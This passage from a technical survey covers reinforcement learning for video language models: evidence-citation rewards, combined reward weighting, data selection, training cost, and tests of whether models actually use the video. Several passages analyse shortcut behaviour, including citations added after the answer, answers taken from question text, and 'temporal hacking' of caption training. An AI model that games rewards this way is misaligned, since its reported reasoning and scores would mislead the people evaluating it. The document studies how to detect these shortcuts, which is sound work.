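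Yang and colleagues also report that an evidence score rose from 0.58 to 0.72 with the frame reward. This score averages the share of valid frame numbers in a response and the overlap between its cited frames and those cited in the model's other responses. Responses that all cite the same wrong frames would therefore score very high.

### Cited evidence and used evidence

Even a correct citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the cited segment. The model has received every frame before it writes its first word, so it may settle on "garlic" as its answer immediately and add "38 to 48 seconds" later because training rewards a citation. The evidence reward is the same whether or not the model used that segment to reach its answer.

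Some tests count an answer only if the cited interval is also right. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fine-Grained Evidence Disentanglement in VideoQA* (2026) reports that existing models' performance collapses under such a requirement. NExT-GQA requires at least half of the cited interval to lie within the true one. The share of questions that passed was 28.2% with ordinary GRPO and 29.1% with TimeThink's reward. On CG-Bench, which uses long videos and accepts any overlap, the share rose only from 3.85% to 4.01%. These tests exclude right answers with wrong citations, but they can't show whether the model chose the answer or the interval first.

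Other checks of the finished text have the same limit. Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B rate how faithful the reasoning was on a five-point scale. A judge can see whether a sentence matches the video but not whether it influenced the answer. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) reward a model on image problems when its steps match a stored solution. They acknowledge that agreement between the last step and the answer is not evidence of faithful reasoning.

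Finding out whether a model depends on its evidence requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. The simplest experiment is to ask for the answer before the reasoning, and the comparison in *VideoAuto-R1* comes close to this. On questions about objects and actions, the model often reached the same answer with reasoning as it did directly, so the reasoning text probably contributed little. But Video-R1 scored seven points lower on Charades-STA when it reasoned first, so there the reasoning did change the answers, mostly for the worse.

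A tester can also edit the citation. The tester stops the model after it writes "the garlic goes in at 38 to 48 seconds", changes the times to 300 to 310, and lets it continue. If the question is when the garlic goes in and the model still answers 38 to 48, it isn't using what it wrote. If the question is what the cook adds, the tester would have to change the observation too, for example from garlic to wine.

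The tester can also remove the cited frames and, in a separate run, the same number of other frames. Suppose accuracy is 70% with all frames, 45% without the cited frames and 68% without the other frames. The model then depends on the frames it cites. If accuracy is 68% in both removal tests, the model may not be using the frames it cites, or the garlic may also be visible elsewhere, perhaps in a bowl at the start. The tester can also record the probability of the answer, which can fall even when the answer stays the same. EVA's check requires a copy of the base model to reach the same answer from the retrieved frames. This measures whether those frames are sufficient but doesn't show that the agent needed them.

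The main evaluations of TimeThink, TAR, ProcessThinker and RLER rely on accuracy, overlap, valid frame numbers or a judge's ratings. A model that chose its answer first and its evidence afterwards could do well on all of them. TimeThink offers one small hint that its citations depend on the video. In the examples shown, its timestamps became more precise when the frame rate doubled, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO gave the same output at both frame rates.

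For still images, *Faithful-MR1* (2026) builds the removal experiment into training. The program masks the image regions that contain the evidence and measures how much the model's prediction of each word changes:

$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t$ are the predicted probabilities for word $t$ with the original and the masked image. Words with a high $D_t$ depend on the evidence. A rollout earns an extra reward if its answer is correct and the model's attention to the image is more than twice as high at those words as at the others. The ground truth is a set of boxes that Gemini-3-Flash drew around the evidence. Adding this reward raised the average over seven tests from 49.2% to 51.3%, the largest gain in the ablation after that from GRPO itself. However, attention to an image is only an indirect sign that the model uses it.

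The paper also measures whether models use the facts they state. For 788 geometry and other mathematics problems, Gemini-3-Flash listed the visual facts that each solution needs. It then judged whether the response stated each fact correctly and whether the derivation relied on it. The last column gives the product of the two rates.

| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts used | Correct answers | All facts stated and used |
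|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 37% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2% | 54.3% | 41.4% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 26.5% | 41% |
| … trained with VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 41.9% | 41% |
| … trained with *Faithful-MR1* | 61.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% | 41% |

Vision-SR1, which was rewarded for describing the image, stated the most facts but left half of them unused. In one problem it correctly read an angle as 55° and then calculated with 125°. Rewarding a model for stating evidence can therefore make it state more without using more. But the last column weakens the paper's claim that its method makes models use more of what they see. After training with that method, the share of needed facts that the model both stated and used was no higher than before. The main change was that it stated fewer facts it didn't use. The untrained model also used its facts more faithfully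 than its accuracy of 26.5% would suggest, so faithful use alone doesn't explain which models answer correctly.

How much of this a designer has to test depends on what the citations are for. If viewers will click on a cited time to check an answer, the designer only needs to test that the citation is right and that removing those frames changes the answer, even if the model wrote the citation last. If the designer is using long reasoning because it is supposed to improve the answers, the editing experiment matters more. It requires only a few hundred finished responses, with no new labels or training.

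## Combining rewards and scaling up training

Rewarding evidence as well as answers gives each rollout several scores, but GRPO uses a single number, so most systems add the scores. *Zoom-Zero* (Shen, Chen et al., 2025) gives a small example of how the sum can reinforce the wrong part of a response. In the example, each of five rollouts contains an answer, scored 0 or 1, and a time interval, scored by tIoU.

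| Rollout | tIoU | Answer | Sum | Advantage from sum | Advantage from tIoU alone | Advantage from answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.06 | −1.40 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.54 | +0.44 | −1.22 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | +1.34 | +0.07 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.58 | +1.55 | −1.22 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.70 | −0.66 | +0.82 |

Rollout 1's interval misses the event completely, but its correct answer lifts its summed reward just above the group's average. Training therefore makes the whole response slightly more likely, including the wrong interval. Rollout 4 has the best interval of the five but a wrong answer, so training makes that interval less likely.

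The example is harsh because its two best intervals come with wrong answers. If good intervals and correct answers were unrelated, a better interval would still raise the summed reward on average, and errors like these would cancel out over many groups. Adding the rewards would then make learning noisier and slower, but wouldn't push it in the wrong direction.

### Giving each reward to the words that earned it

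Shen and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward. Their model writes its final interval between special tags, so the program can locate it. The words in the interval get the advantage from tIoU, and the rest of the response gets the advantage from the answer. In rollout 1, training now discourages the interval (−1.40) and encourages everything else (+0.82). In rollout 4, it does the reverse, with +1.55 for the interval and −1.22 for everything else.

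The full method averages in two more advantages for all words, one from the format reward and one from a zoom reward. For the zoom reward, the program extracts the predicted interval, shows it to the model at a higher resolution and repeats the question. A correct answer earns 1. In one example, the model misses a small "29%" when it is given the whole video but can read it in the enlarged segment.

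The zoom reward hardly discourages overlong intervals, because a longer segment only lowers the resolution somewhat. On the NExT-GQA test set, the trained model's intervals covered 94.7% of the labelled time on average, but only 43.2% of the predicted time fell within the labelled time.

The training data for the following comparison included questions from NExT-GQA but none from ReXTime.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NExT-GQA, answers | NExT-GQA, mIoU | ReXTime, answers | ReXTime, mIoU |
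|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 20.2% | 51.1% | 27.4% |
| Rewards added | 69.6% | 35.3% | 58.3% | 39.2% |
| Separate advantages | 69.9% | 36.9% | 59.8% | 41.5% |
| Rewards added, with zoom reward | 70.4% | 36.3% | 60.2% | 40.9% |
| Separate advantages, with zoom reward | 70.7% | 37.6% | 62.0% | 43.2% |

Computing a separate advantage for each reward raised mIoU by about two points and answer accuracy by less. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary GRPO with the rewards summed, so a designer can start by summing the rewards and refine the method later.

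*Zoom-Zero* normalises each reward separately and assigns it to particular words. Li and colleagues, who built the PARSE-60K training set, tested separate normalisation alone. With 16 rollouts per question, it raised R1@0.5 by one point on the corrected Charades-STA and not at all on ActivityNet. Assigning rewards to particular words may therefore account for much of the gain in *Zoom-Zero*, although the two studies used different models and data.

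Two weaknesses remain. First, when the model mentions times in its reasoning, before the final interval, those tokens get the advantage computed from the answer reward. In rollout 4, training therefore discourages the reasoning that found the event. Using the tIoU advantage for every timestamp would help. Second, normalising the two rewards separately magnifies trivial differences between intervals, which would hardly matter if the rewards were added together before normalisation.

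### Choosing weights when rewards conflict

Some rewards pull in opposite directions. A length reward favours short responses, while a hard question may need a longer one. Li and colleagues give the full length reward up to 1,596 tokens and then reduce it steadily until it reaches 0 at 4,096:

$$R_{\text{length}} = 1 - \frac{L - 1596}{2500}$$

Suppose one rollout reaches a tIoU of 0.7 in 3,096 tokens and another reaches 0.3 in 1,500 tokens. Their length rewards are 0.4 and 1. If tIoU and length count equally, the shorter, less accurate rollout scores higher, at 1.3 against 1.1. If the weight of tIoU is doubled, the more accurate rollout scores 1.8 and the shorter one 1.6.

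Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with several sets of weights and tested it on the corrected Charades-STA, whose videos last about half a minute.

| Weights for format, task and length | R1@0.5 | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| Set separately for each group | 43.4% | 579 |

Giving the length reward a moderate weight shortened responses without reducing accuracy, while a heavy weight lowered accuracy by about five points. Equal weights, which many designers would try first, did clearly worse than giving the task reward double weight. The paper treats the four fixed settings as changes to a single ratio, but equal weights also make the format reward count for more relative to the task reward, so the length reward may not be the only cause of the worse result.

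The last row uses a method called Group-Relative Advantage Balancing (GRAB). For each group, the program calculates how strongly the rewards correlate across the rollouts. If $C$ is the table of these correlations, it chooses weights $\alpha$ that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise

$$\alpha^\top C\,\alpha$$

The method gives more weight to rewards that move against each other and less to rewards that duplicate each other. For example, if tIoU and length have a correlation of −0.6 in a group and format is uncorrelated with both, the weights are 0.42 for tIoU, 0.42 for length and 0.17 for format. The program applies these weights to the original rewards, then normalises the result as GRPO normally does. If only two rewards vary within a group, each gets a weight of one half, which is the same as equal weighting.

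GRAB's main gain over the best fixed weights is shorter responses, with 13 to 39% fewer tokens across four test sets at about the same accuracy. Its lead in the table is only half a point, though that is more than the spread between training runs (each score is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points or less). The comparison with a single length weight that changes during training is more convincing. Li and colleagues tuned that weight until responses were about as long as GRAB's, and GRAB still scored 3.2 points higher on Charades-STA and 2.0 higher on Video-MME.

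GRAB saves a designer from training several models to find good weights, but the designer can no longer choose which reward matters most. During training, the length reward had an average weight of 0.46 and the task reward only 0.39. A badly designed reward that often contradicts the correct answer would get a high weight for the same reason. If accuracy matters much more than length, fixed weights with a heavier task reward are easier to control.

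### Mixing all-or-nothing and graded rewards

Many systems train on several tasks at once. In Li and colleagues' data, 53% of the questions are grounding questions, which ask for a time interval and use tIoU as the reward. The rest are multiple choice, worth 0 or 1. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, but the same weights affect the two tasks differently. Within the range where the length reward declines, 250 extra tokens lower it by 0.1. This loss can't outweigh a correct answer in a multiple-choice group, but in a grounding group it outweighs an improvement in tIoU from 0.70 to 0.78 if tIoU and the length reward count equally.

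Dividing by the standard deviation creates another imbalance, because four grounding rewards of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 then affect training as much as four multiple-choice rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Without the division, the best grounding rollout gets only +0.015 while the best multiple-choice rollout gets +0.75, so the grounding task has almost no influence. One compromise is to divide by the standard deviation or 0.1, whichever is larger. The best multiple-choice rollout then still gets +1.73, and the best grounding rollout gets +0.15.

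The balance between tasks also shifts during training. Once a model answers 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, about 43% of groups of eight contain only correct answers and give no signal about correctness. Rewards within a grounding group rarely tie once the predictions overlap the event. If every grounding group still gives a signal, grounding makes up 53% of the questions but about two-thirds of the informative groups. Counting informative groups separately for each task would show this shift.

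*EasyVideoR1* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides training software that scores answers to each question with one of eleven kinds of rule, including exact match, box overlap, ROUGE and a judge model. This makes it easy to add a task, but the designer still has to check whether the new task's scores vary as much as those of the other tasks.

Reward rules for special cases also need checking. When the model gives one interval and the label has several, Li and colleagues use the larger of a "coverage ratio" and the overlap with the whole span of the event. If the coverage ratio is the share of labelled time that the prediction covers, as the name suggests, a model can get full marks by answering with the whole video.

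### Which examples still teach the model

The designer can also improve training by choosing better examples. *TimeLens* runs the model on every example beforehand and defines difficulty as 1 minus the tIoU of its prediction. It then selects examples around a target difficulty, correcting for how common each level is. Performance rose with the average difficulty and levelled off at about 0.75, which corresponds to a tIoU of 0.25. This is close to the tIoU of around 0.3 that the developers of Time-R1 favoured. (The appendix of *TimeLens* gives the target difficulty as 0.05, which would select examples the model had nearly solved. The figure may refer to tIoU instead.)

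Selecting difficult examples also raises the share of wrong labels, because a correct prediction scores badly against a wrong interval. If 10% of the labels are wrong, and the model scores low on all of these and on 40% of the correctly labelled examples, wrong labels make up 22% of the difficult examples. *TimeLens* relabelled all of its data before selecting for difficulty, so a designer with noisier labels should probably choose a lower target difficulty.

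More training on good examples can also do harm. *TimeLens* selected about 12,000 examples and tested the model repeatedly during training. The model's scores peaked when the tIoU reward and the spread of rewards within groups had both levelled off, then fell. The final Qwen2.5-VL models therefore trained for only about 310 steps of eight examples each, or roughly 2,500 examples. The paper doesn't explain the decline. The lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model is one possible cause, so the best stopping point may differ in other set-ups. Saving the model at regular intervals and testing each version on separate data is safer than relying on the reward curve alone.

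Ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect on Qwen3-VL because its rollouts were already too similar to one another. *TimeLens* addressed this by adding a short round of SFT first. After both stages, the 8B model's mIoU had risen from 48.3% to 55.2% on the corrected Charades-STA and by about six points on each of the other two test sets. Part of that gain may come from the SFT.

A training set also becomes less useful as the model improves. Shen and colleagues trained in two stages and filtered the data again between stages, using eight new responses per example. They dropped questions that the model always answered correctly and grounding examples on which its best tIoU was less than 0.1 above its average. About 30% of the ActivityNet and NExT-GQA examples remained for the second stage. Like the filter for Time-R1, the grounding filter also removes events that the model can't find at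 all.

### Making examples easier or harder

*DeepVideo-R1* (Park, Na et al., 2025) changes training examples that are too hard or too easy instead of dropping them. It compares the average reward on each question with the average over recent training steps. If a question is harder than usual, the method gives the model the reference answer, has it write several chains of reasoning towards that answer, and adds part of the best one to the question as a hint. If a question is easier than usual, the method adds random noise to the video frames. The further the question's average reward is from the recent average, the longer the hint or the stronger the noise.

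They combined this with a different training rule, Reg-GRPO, which has no clipping. It measures how much each rollout's log-probability has changed, normalises these changes within the group and trains the model to make them match the advantages.

The table shows accuracy on SEED-Bench-R1, which includes questions about what a person should do next.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Familiar surroundings | New surroundings | New tasks and surroundings |
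|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| GRPO with changed examples | 41.7% | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| Reg-GRPO | 44.2% | 44.2% | 39.5% |
| Reg-GRPO with changed examples | 48.1% | 51.1% | 44.0% |

Changing the examples added one or two points to ordinary GRPO's score and about four to seven to Reg-GRPO's. The paper reports a larger gain of 7.7 points in the last column, but it measures that gain from 36.3% for Reg-GRPO alone, whereas this comparison has 39.5%. In new surroundings, noise alone raised Reg-GRPO's score to 46.9%, hints alone to 47.3%, and both together to 51.1%. However, when Park and colleagues trained the 3B model on Video-R1's data, its Video-MME score fell from 54.4% to 51.1%, although its scores on Video-MMMU and MMVU each rose by almost five points.

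Hints carry a risk specific to video. If the sampled frames don't show garlic, a hint that mentions it lets the model answer correctly without seeing it, and training then reinforces reading the hint. Hinting at where to look would be safer, for example by naming a time or adding frames from the labelled interval. Noise doesn't affect questions the model can answer from the wording alone, so those groups still give no training signal.

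*EasyVideoR1* offers a simpler option for hard questions. It can replace one of the eight rollouts with a response collected earlier from a stronger model. If the stored response is correct and the model's own seven attempts all fail, the stored response gets +2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38. Training on this group is close to supervised fine-tuning on a single example. *EasyVideoR1* doesn't report how much the replacement helps.

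### What a training run costs

Each training step takes a lot of computation with video, because the training software must decode the frames, run them through the vision encoder and then process thousands of visual tokens. Qin and colleagues found that existing software decoded the same video up to three times per step. Their program decodes each video once before training and stores the selected, resized frames. They measured the effect using an 8B model on 32 GPUs, with up to 256 frames per video.

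| Part of a training step | Decoding during training | Stored frames |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 82.1 s | 53.9 s |
| Running the reference model | 53.6 s | 18.8 s |
| Updating the model | about 54 s | about 54 s |
| Whole step | 194.5 s | 131.9 s |

Using stored frames made the whole step 1.47 times as fast. Much of the time saved comes from the reference model, which GRPO needs only to penalize the trained model for drifting away from it. Qin and colleagues left out this penalty in their main training run. Based on the times in the table, stored frames would make the step only about 1.25 times as fast in a program that skips the reference model.

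This speed requires a lot of storage. The frames of a ten-minute video take up about 360 megabytes, so 100,000 such videos would need about 36 terabytes. Changing the frame rate or resolution also requires creating new files, which is inconvenient for a designer who is still experimenting with both.

*Scaling RL to Long Videos* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) saves work at the next stage by storing the vision encoder's output and reusing it across rollouts. For an hour of video at one frame per second, eight rollouts then require 3,600 frame encodings instead of 28,800. The system also splits the frames among several GPUs for encoding, and later splits the long token sequence among them. Training was up to 2.1 times as fast with 512 frames per video, and one machine with eight A100 GPUs could train on 3,600 frames per video. If the update also uses the stored encodings, the encoder can't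 learn, but some developers freeze it anyway, as in *TimeLens*.

In Li and colleagues' system, using more rollouts per question improved results but slowed training. A training step took 53 seconds with four rollouts, 108 seconds with eight and 211 seconds with 16. Under equal weights, going from eight to 16 raised R1@0.5 on Charades-STA from 38.3% to 40.6% and accuracy on Video-MME from 60.2% to 65.6%. The eight-rollout score on Video-MME was below the 63.4% the model achieved before this training pipeline, so training with too few rollouts can reduce accuracy.

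Using rewards better can reduce the number of rollouts needed. With four rollouts, the full *Zoom-Zero* method reached an mIoU of 35.2% on NExT-GQA and 40.1% on ReXTime, about the same as ordinary GRPO with eight (35.3% and 39.2%). The zoom reward requires the model to look at the video a second time, but this made each training step only 15% longer. Neither study compared larger groups of rollouts with longer training at the same total compute.

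The compute needed for a full training run varies widely. *TimeLens* took about four hours on eight H20 GPUs, or 33 GPU-hours, including example selection. *EasyVideoR1* took about 20 hours on 32 of the more powerful H200 GPUs, or 640 GPU-hours. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over ten tests from 62.1% to 64.4%. The gains were close to seven points on VideoMathQA and on Video-Holmes, which asks about suspense films, but only 0.7 points on LVBench, which uses long videos.

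Creating the data can take far more computation than training on it. Huang and colleagues used about 80,000 H100 GPU-hours to produce 104,000 questions with written reasoning, or about 46 minutes of GPU time per question. One model captioned the videos in ten-second clips, and DeepSeek-R1, a text model with 671 billion parameters, wrote questions, reasoning and answers from the captions. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer doesn't use the written reasoning, so a designer who skips SFT can avoid part of this computation.

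### How far more data helps

*Video-RTS* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) matched Video-R1 with about 6,000 multiple-choice questions and no SFT. Video-R1 used 165,000 of its 169,000 examples for SFT and only about 4,000 for reinforcement learning, fewer than *Video-RTS* used. The comparison therefore shows that a model can do without the SFT, but it provides little evidence about how much data reinforcement learning needs.

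Wang and colleagues also report that training on many more than 6,000 questions brought only marginal gains. They instead used more computation to answer each question. Their model answers a question several times from a few frames. If the answers disagree, it doubles the number of frames and tries again, up to a limit, and then takes a majority vote. With this addition, the model beat Video-R1 by an average of 2.4 points on five tests. The method can stop too early if all the answers agree on a wrong guess, which is likely when the question's wording suggests an answer.

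Huang and colleagues' LongVILA-R1 used much more data, with 36,000 examples for SFT and 170,000 for reinforcement learning, of which 102,000 came from existing datasets. It outperformed its base model, LongVILA-7B, on all six tests in the main comparison and scored 65.1% on Video-MME with 512 frames. *Zoom-Zero* reached 66.0% on the same test after training on about 23,000 examples, but its base model had already scored 65.2%. Final scores like these depend mainly on the starting model, so they don't show how much the extra data contributed.

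The clearest results so far, from *TimeLens* and *Video-RTS*, suggest that a few thousand suitable questions provide most of the benefit when the task and the model stay the same. One likely reason is that the model soon solves many of the questions, which then stop producing a training signal. New questions that are difficult for the current model may still help when more of the original kind do not. A designer could test this by training one model on 20,000 questions selected once and another on the same number selected in four rounds.

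Much less is known about the effect of training video length, because published results usually vary the length of the test videos instead. In Park and colleagues' tests on LongVideoBench, ordinary GRPO improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 6.5 points on videos of 8 to 15 seconds, by 6.6 on videos of 3 to 10 minutes and by 4.6 on videos of 15 minutes to an hour, but lowered its score by 2.6 points on videos of 15 to 60 seconds. These figures show no clear trend, and they don't measure whether training on longer videos would have helped. *Zoom-Zero* used longer videos in its second stage of training, most of which averaged 13 minutes, but it changed the questions at the same time.

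At one frame per second, an hour-long video uses as many frames as 120 half-minute clips. A model might learn more per question from long videos but less per unit of computing time, so for a fair comparison, the designer should compare long and short videos both at an equal number of questions and at an equal number of frames.

There is little evidence on how the number of training tasks affects performance. Qin and colleagues and Li and colleagues each report results for only one mixture of tasks, with no version trained on fewer. Shen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from LVBench, where the untrained Qwen2.5-VL scored 45.3%, TVG-R1, trained with rewards for intervals and format only, scored 42.3%, and *Zoom-Zero*, which also rewards answers, scored 45.7%. Training on both locating intervals and answering questions may have prevented the drop in score, but TVG-R1 and *Zoom-Zero*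 differ in many other ways.

An experiment at the scale of *Video-RTS* would be a feasible way to test whether training on more tasks helps. A designer could build four training sets of 6,000 questions each, covering one, two, four and eight tasks, and train a model on each set. All four models would then be tested on every task, plus some tasks that appear in none of the sets. Keeping the sets the same size would ensure that any gain from adding tasks was not due to adding questions.

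## Testing whether the model uses the video

A higher test score after training can mean that the model uses the video better or that it guesses better without it. To tell these apart, testers remove part of the input and repeat the question. If the model still answers that the cook adds garlic after the onions when it receives no frames, it didn't need the video for that answer. A model takes a visual shortcut when a question calls for the video but the model answers from the question's wording, general knowledge or a single frame.

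In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a series of such tests on 115 multiple-choice benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. They say a benchmark "breaks" at the first test in which a model with reduced input scores within five percentage points of Gemini 3.5 Flash watching 32 frames.

| What the model receives | Benchmarks that break here first |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
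| Question and options | 13 |
| Answers to other questions in the benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| No test breaks the benchmark | 38 |

So 35 benchmarks break without the model seeing any of the video. They make up 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026, perhaps because language models now write many of the questions and leave clues in the text. But a benchmark can break even if its text doesn't give away the answers. Many of the 17 benchmarks in the first row are so hard that Gemini scores near chance even with the video. The text-only tests also used Claude Opus 5, which may be better at reading questions than Gemini is at watching videos.

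### No video

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models only the questions and options. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 58.2% on Video-MME, 61.1% on VideoMMMU and 63.4% on MMVU, where random choice gets 25.0%, 9.8% and 19.8%. Some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If it guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know, it can work out about 44% of the Video-MME answers from the text. Under the same assumption, GPT-5, which scored 48.2%, can work out about 31%. A benchmark can therefore pass this text-only test one year and fail it the next because models have improved.

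A high score without video mainly means that the questions can be answered without watching. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a test about caring for people with dementia, the four models that did best without frames scored 82 to 85%, and adding frames changed their scores by −1.8 to +0.3 points. These models may be able to use video well, but they had little to gain from it on these questions. Two weaker models, which scored 62.5% and 53.2% without frames, gained 12.5 and 6.7 points.

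Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, replaced the video frames with a black screen. On 600 questions from Video-MME, the accuracy of three open models fell by 24 to 31 points, but all three answered correctly with the video and wrongly without it on only 10.3% of the questions. This count is strict, because a question is excluded if even one model breaks the pattern. On MVBench, accuracy with a black screen varied widely by question type, with 86% for questions about scene transitions and 28% for questions about changes of state.

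A benchmark passes the test only if models score near chance when given only the text. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scores 23.8% without video on 1,017 four-option questions, though a stronger model might find clues that it missed. Song and colleagues used several filters, one of which removed every question that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly from text alone, and kept the 840 hardest of the remaining questions. Without video, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 1.4% on this set and Claude Opus 5 scores 21.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B scores far below chance because the filter also removed questions it had guessed correctly.

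The same filter can clean training data. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of Video-R1's 263,000 training questions from the text alone, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest. The table gives average accuracy on Video-MME, VideoMMMU and MMVU.

| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| … after SFT on Video-R1's data | 50.9% | 53.2% | 55.1% |
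| Video-R1 | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Trained on the filtered questions | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |

The paper credits the filter with a gain of up to 6.2 points over training on all the data. But its all-data baseline is Video-R1, which went through SFT first, and SFT alone had lowered scores by two to four points. The filtered run apparently skipped SFT. Training the same model in the same way on a random sample as large as the filtered set would show how much the filter contributes.

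### One frame, then shuffled frames

If the model fails without the video, the next step is to give it one frame. Song and colleagues ran this test on 78 benchmarks, and on eight of them the model scored within five points of its score with the full video. *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) instead counts the individual questions a model can answer from one frame. Given only the middle frame, GPT-4o could answer about 80% of the questions in TempCompass, a test of temporal perception, but only 4% of those in WorldSense. A question counted if GPT-4o got it right twice, so the count may include lucky guesses that the model repeated.

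A correct answer from one frame shows that the model doesn't need motion or order to answer the question. A model that answers wrongly may not need them either, because the middle frame may not show the garlic and another single frame might be enough to answer the question.

Shuffling changes only the order of the frames. *Lost in Time* (2024) used both tests on MVBench and found that models could solve tasks such as "Fine-grained Action" from a random frame or a shuffled video. Newer benchmarks still have this problem. On the 51 that reached this stage in Song's audit, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after shuffling. That ratio somewhat understates the loss because accuracy includes correct guesses. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60% to 57.6%, the model keeps 96% of its score but loses 7% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

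Lee found that frame order added almost nothing for sixteen open models. He also reports in the text that temporal reasoning questions barely depend on the video, with models losing 0 to 9 points when a black screen replaces it. But his table lists losses of 16 to 25 points for the same questions. Those figures are almost identical to the ones for action reasoning, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

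If a model's answer stays the same after the frames are shuffled, either the question doesn't need the frame order or the model ignores it. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) assumes the first explanation. It removes questions that models can answer from text, shuffles the frames twice, and labels a question "semantic" if both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o stay correct. Testing a model rather than a benchmark requires starting with questions that do need the order. It also requires checking the timestamps, because if Qwen3-VL's written times move with the frames, the model can use them to restore the order.

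### Subtitles removed

Subtitles helped Qwen3-VL-8B considerably in the ParaVT tests. Removing them shows how much a model relies on them, but not whether it uses the picture when it has both. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given both favored the text.

Four test runs separate the contribution of the frames from that of the subtitles. Suppose a model scores 45% with neither, 62% with subtitles only, 60% with frames only and 68% with both. Frames then add 15 points without subtitles but only 6 with them. Whether the smaller gain is a fault depends on the question. In a cooking video, subtitles are proper evidence of what the cook says, but not of what she puts in the pan without mentioning it.

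### A different video

The most informative test keeps the question the same but changes the video so that the correct answer changes. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DyBench, a set of 1,507 such pairs made by playing clips backwards, mirroring them, or joining two events in the opposite order. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos.

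| Model | Full videos | One frame | Shuffled frames | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.9% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4% | 7.2% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The shortcuts score below chance because a model that gives both videos the same answer always gets one of them wrong. On *TimeBlind* (2026), another test with closely matched videos, GPT-5 scored 1.5% from text alone, 4.5% from one frame and 3.0% from shuffled frames.

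A low pair score can still have causes other than an inability to perceive order. GPT-5.1 answered 76.7% of the questions about the original DyBench videos correctly and 63.7% overall, so it must have answered only about 51% of those about the altered videos correctly. It may default to the usual course of events, or it may do worse on reversed footage because such footage is unusual.

### Temporal hacking

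Several teams have tried to build these tests into training. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) starts from captions. A model that learns to caption videos can often infer the whole caption from the first or last frame, and training rewards it just the same. The paper calls this temporal hacking. To measure how far a caption allows it, a program compares the model's average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token) with one random frame and with all frames:

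$$T = L_{\text{one frame}} - L_{\text{all frames}}$$

If the loss is 2.1 with one frame and 1.6 with the full video, $T$ is 0.5, and the full video makes each correct token about 1.65 times as probable on average. If $T$ is near 0, one frame predicts the tokens about as well as the full video. Models trained on captions with a higher $T$ did better on several tests and spread their attention over more frames.

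This account implies that the text should describe as many frames as possible individually, and also how they change. The method makes data for supervised training and, despite its name, is not a reward for reinforcement learning. Detectors record where each person or object is, what it looks like and what it does in each frame, and a tracker links these records over time. The model receives the details for one or a few moments and has to fill in the rest. For example, given the cook's position at one moment, it has to trace her path through the other frames.

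Adding 325,000 of these examples raised MVBench accuracy from 54.6% to 58.8%. The same amount of ordinary video data raised it to 57.7%, so most of this gain may come from having more data. The new examples have a clearer advantage on TGIF-QA, a test with short animated clips, where they raised the score from 54.7% to 56.4% while ordinary data lowered it to 53.4%. On Video-MME, however, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 52.6%. Giving the model 32 frames instead of eight changed its scores by half a point or less, which would be surprising if it had learned to use every frame.

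### A bonus for using the order

Video-R1 brings the shuffling test into reinforcement learning through a method called T-GRPO. For each video question, the model answers eight times with the frames in order and four times with the frames shuffled. If $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups, each correct response to the ordered video earns a bonus:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } p \ge \tilde p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

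The shuffled responses serve only for this comparison, and the model doesn't learn from them directly.

Feng and colleagues write in their introduction that the ordered group has to do better than the shuffled one, but under their formula a tie also earns the bonus. Because ties count and the groups are small, a model that is right half the time with either order would still get the bonus on about 58% of questions. Tang and colleagues describe a version that requires a margin. With a margin of 0.25, the same model would get the bonus on about 27% of questions.

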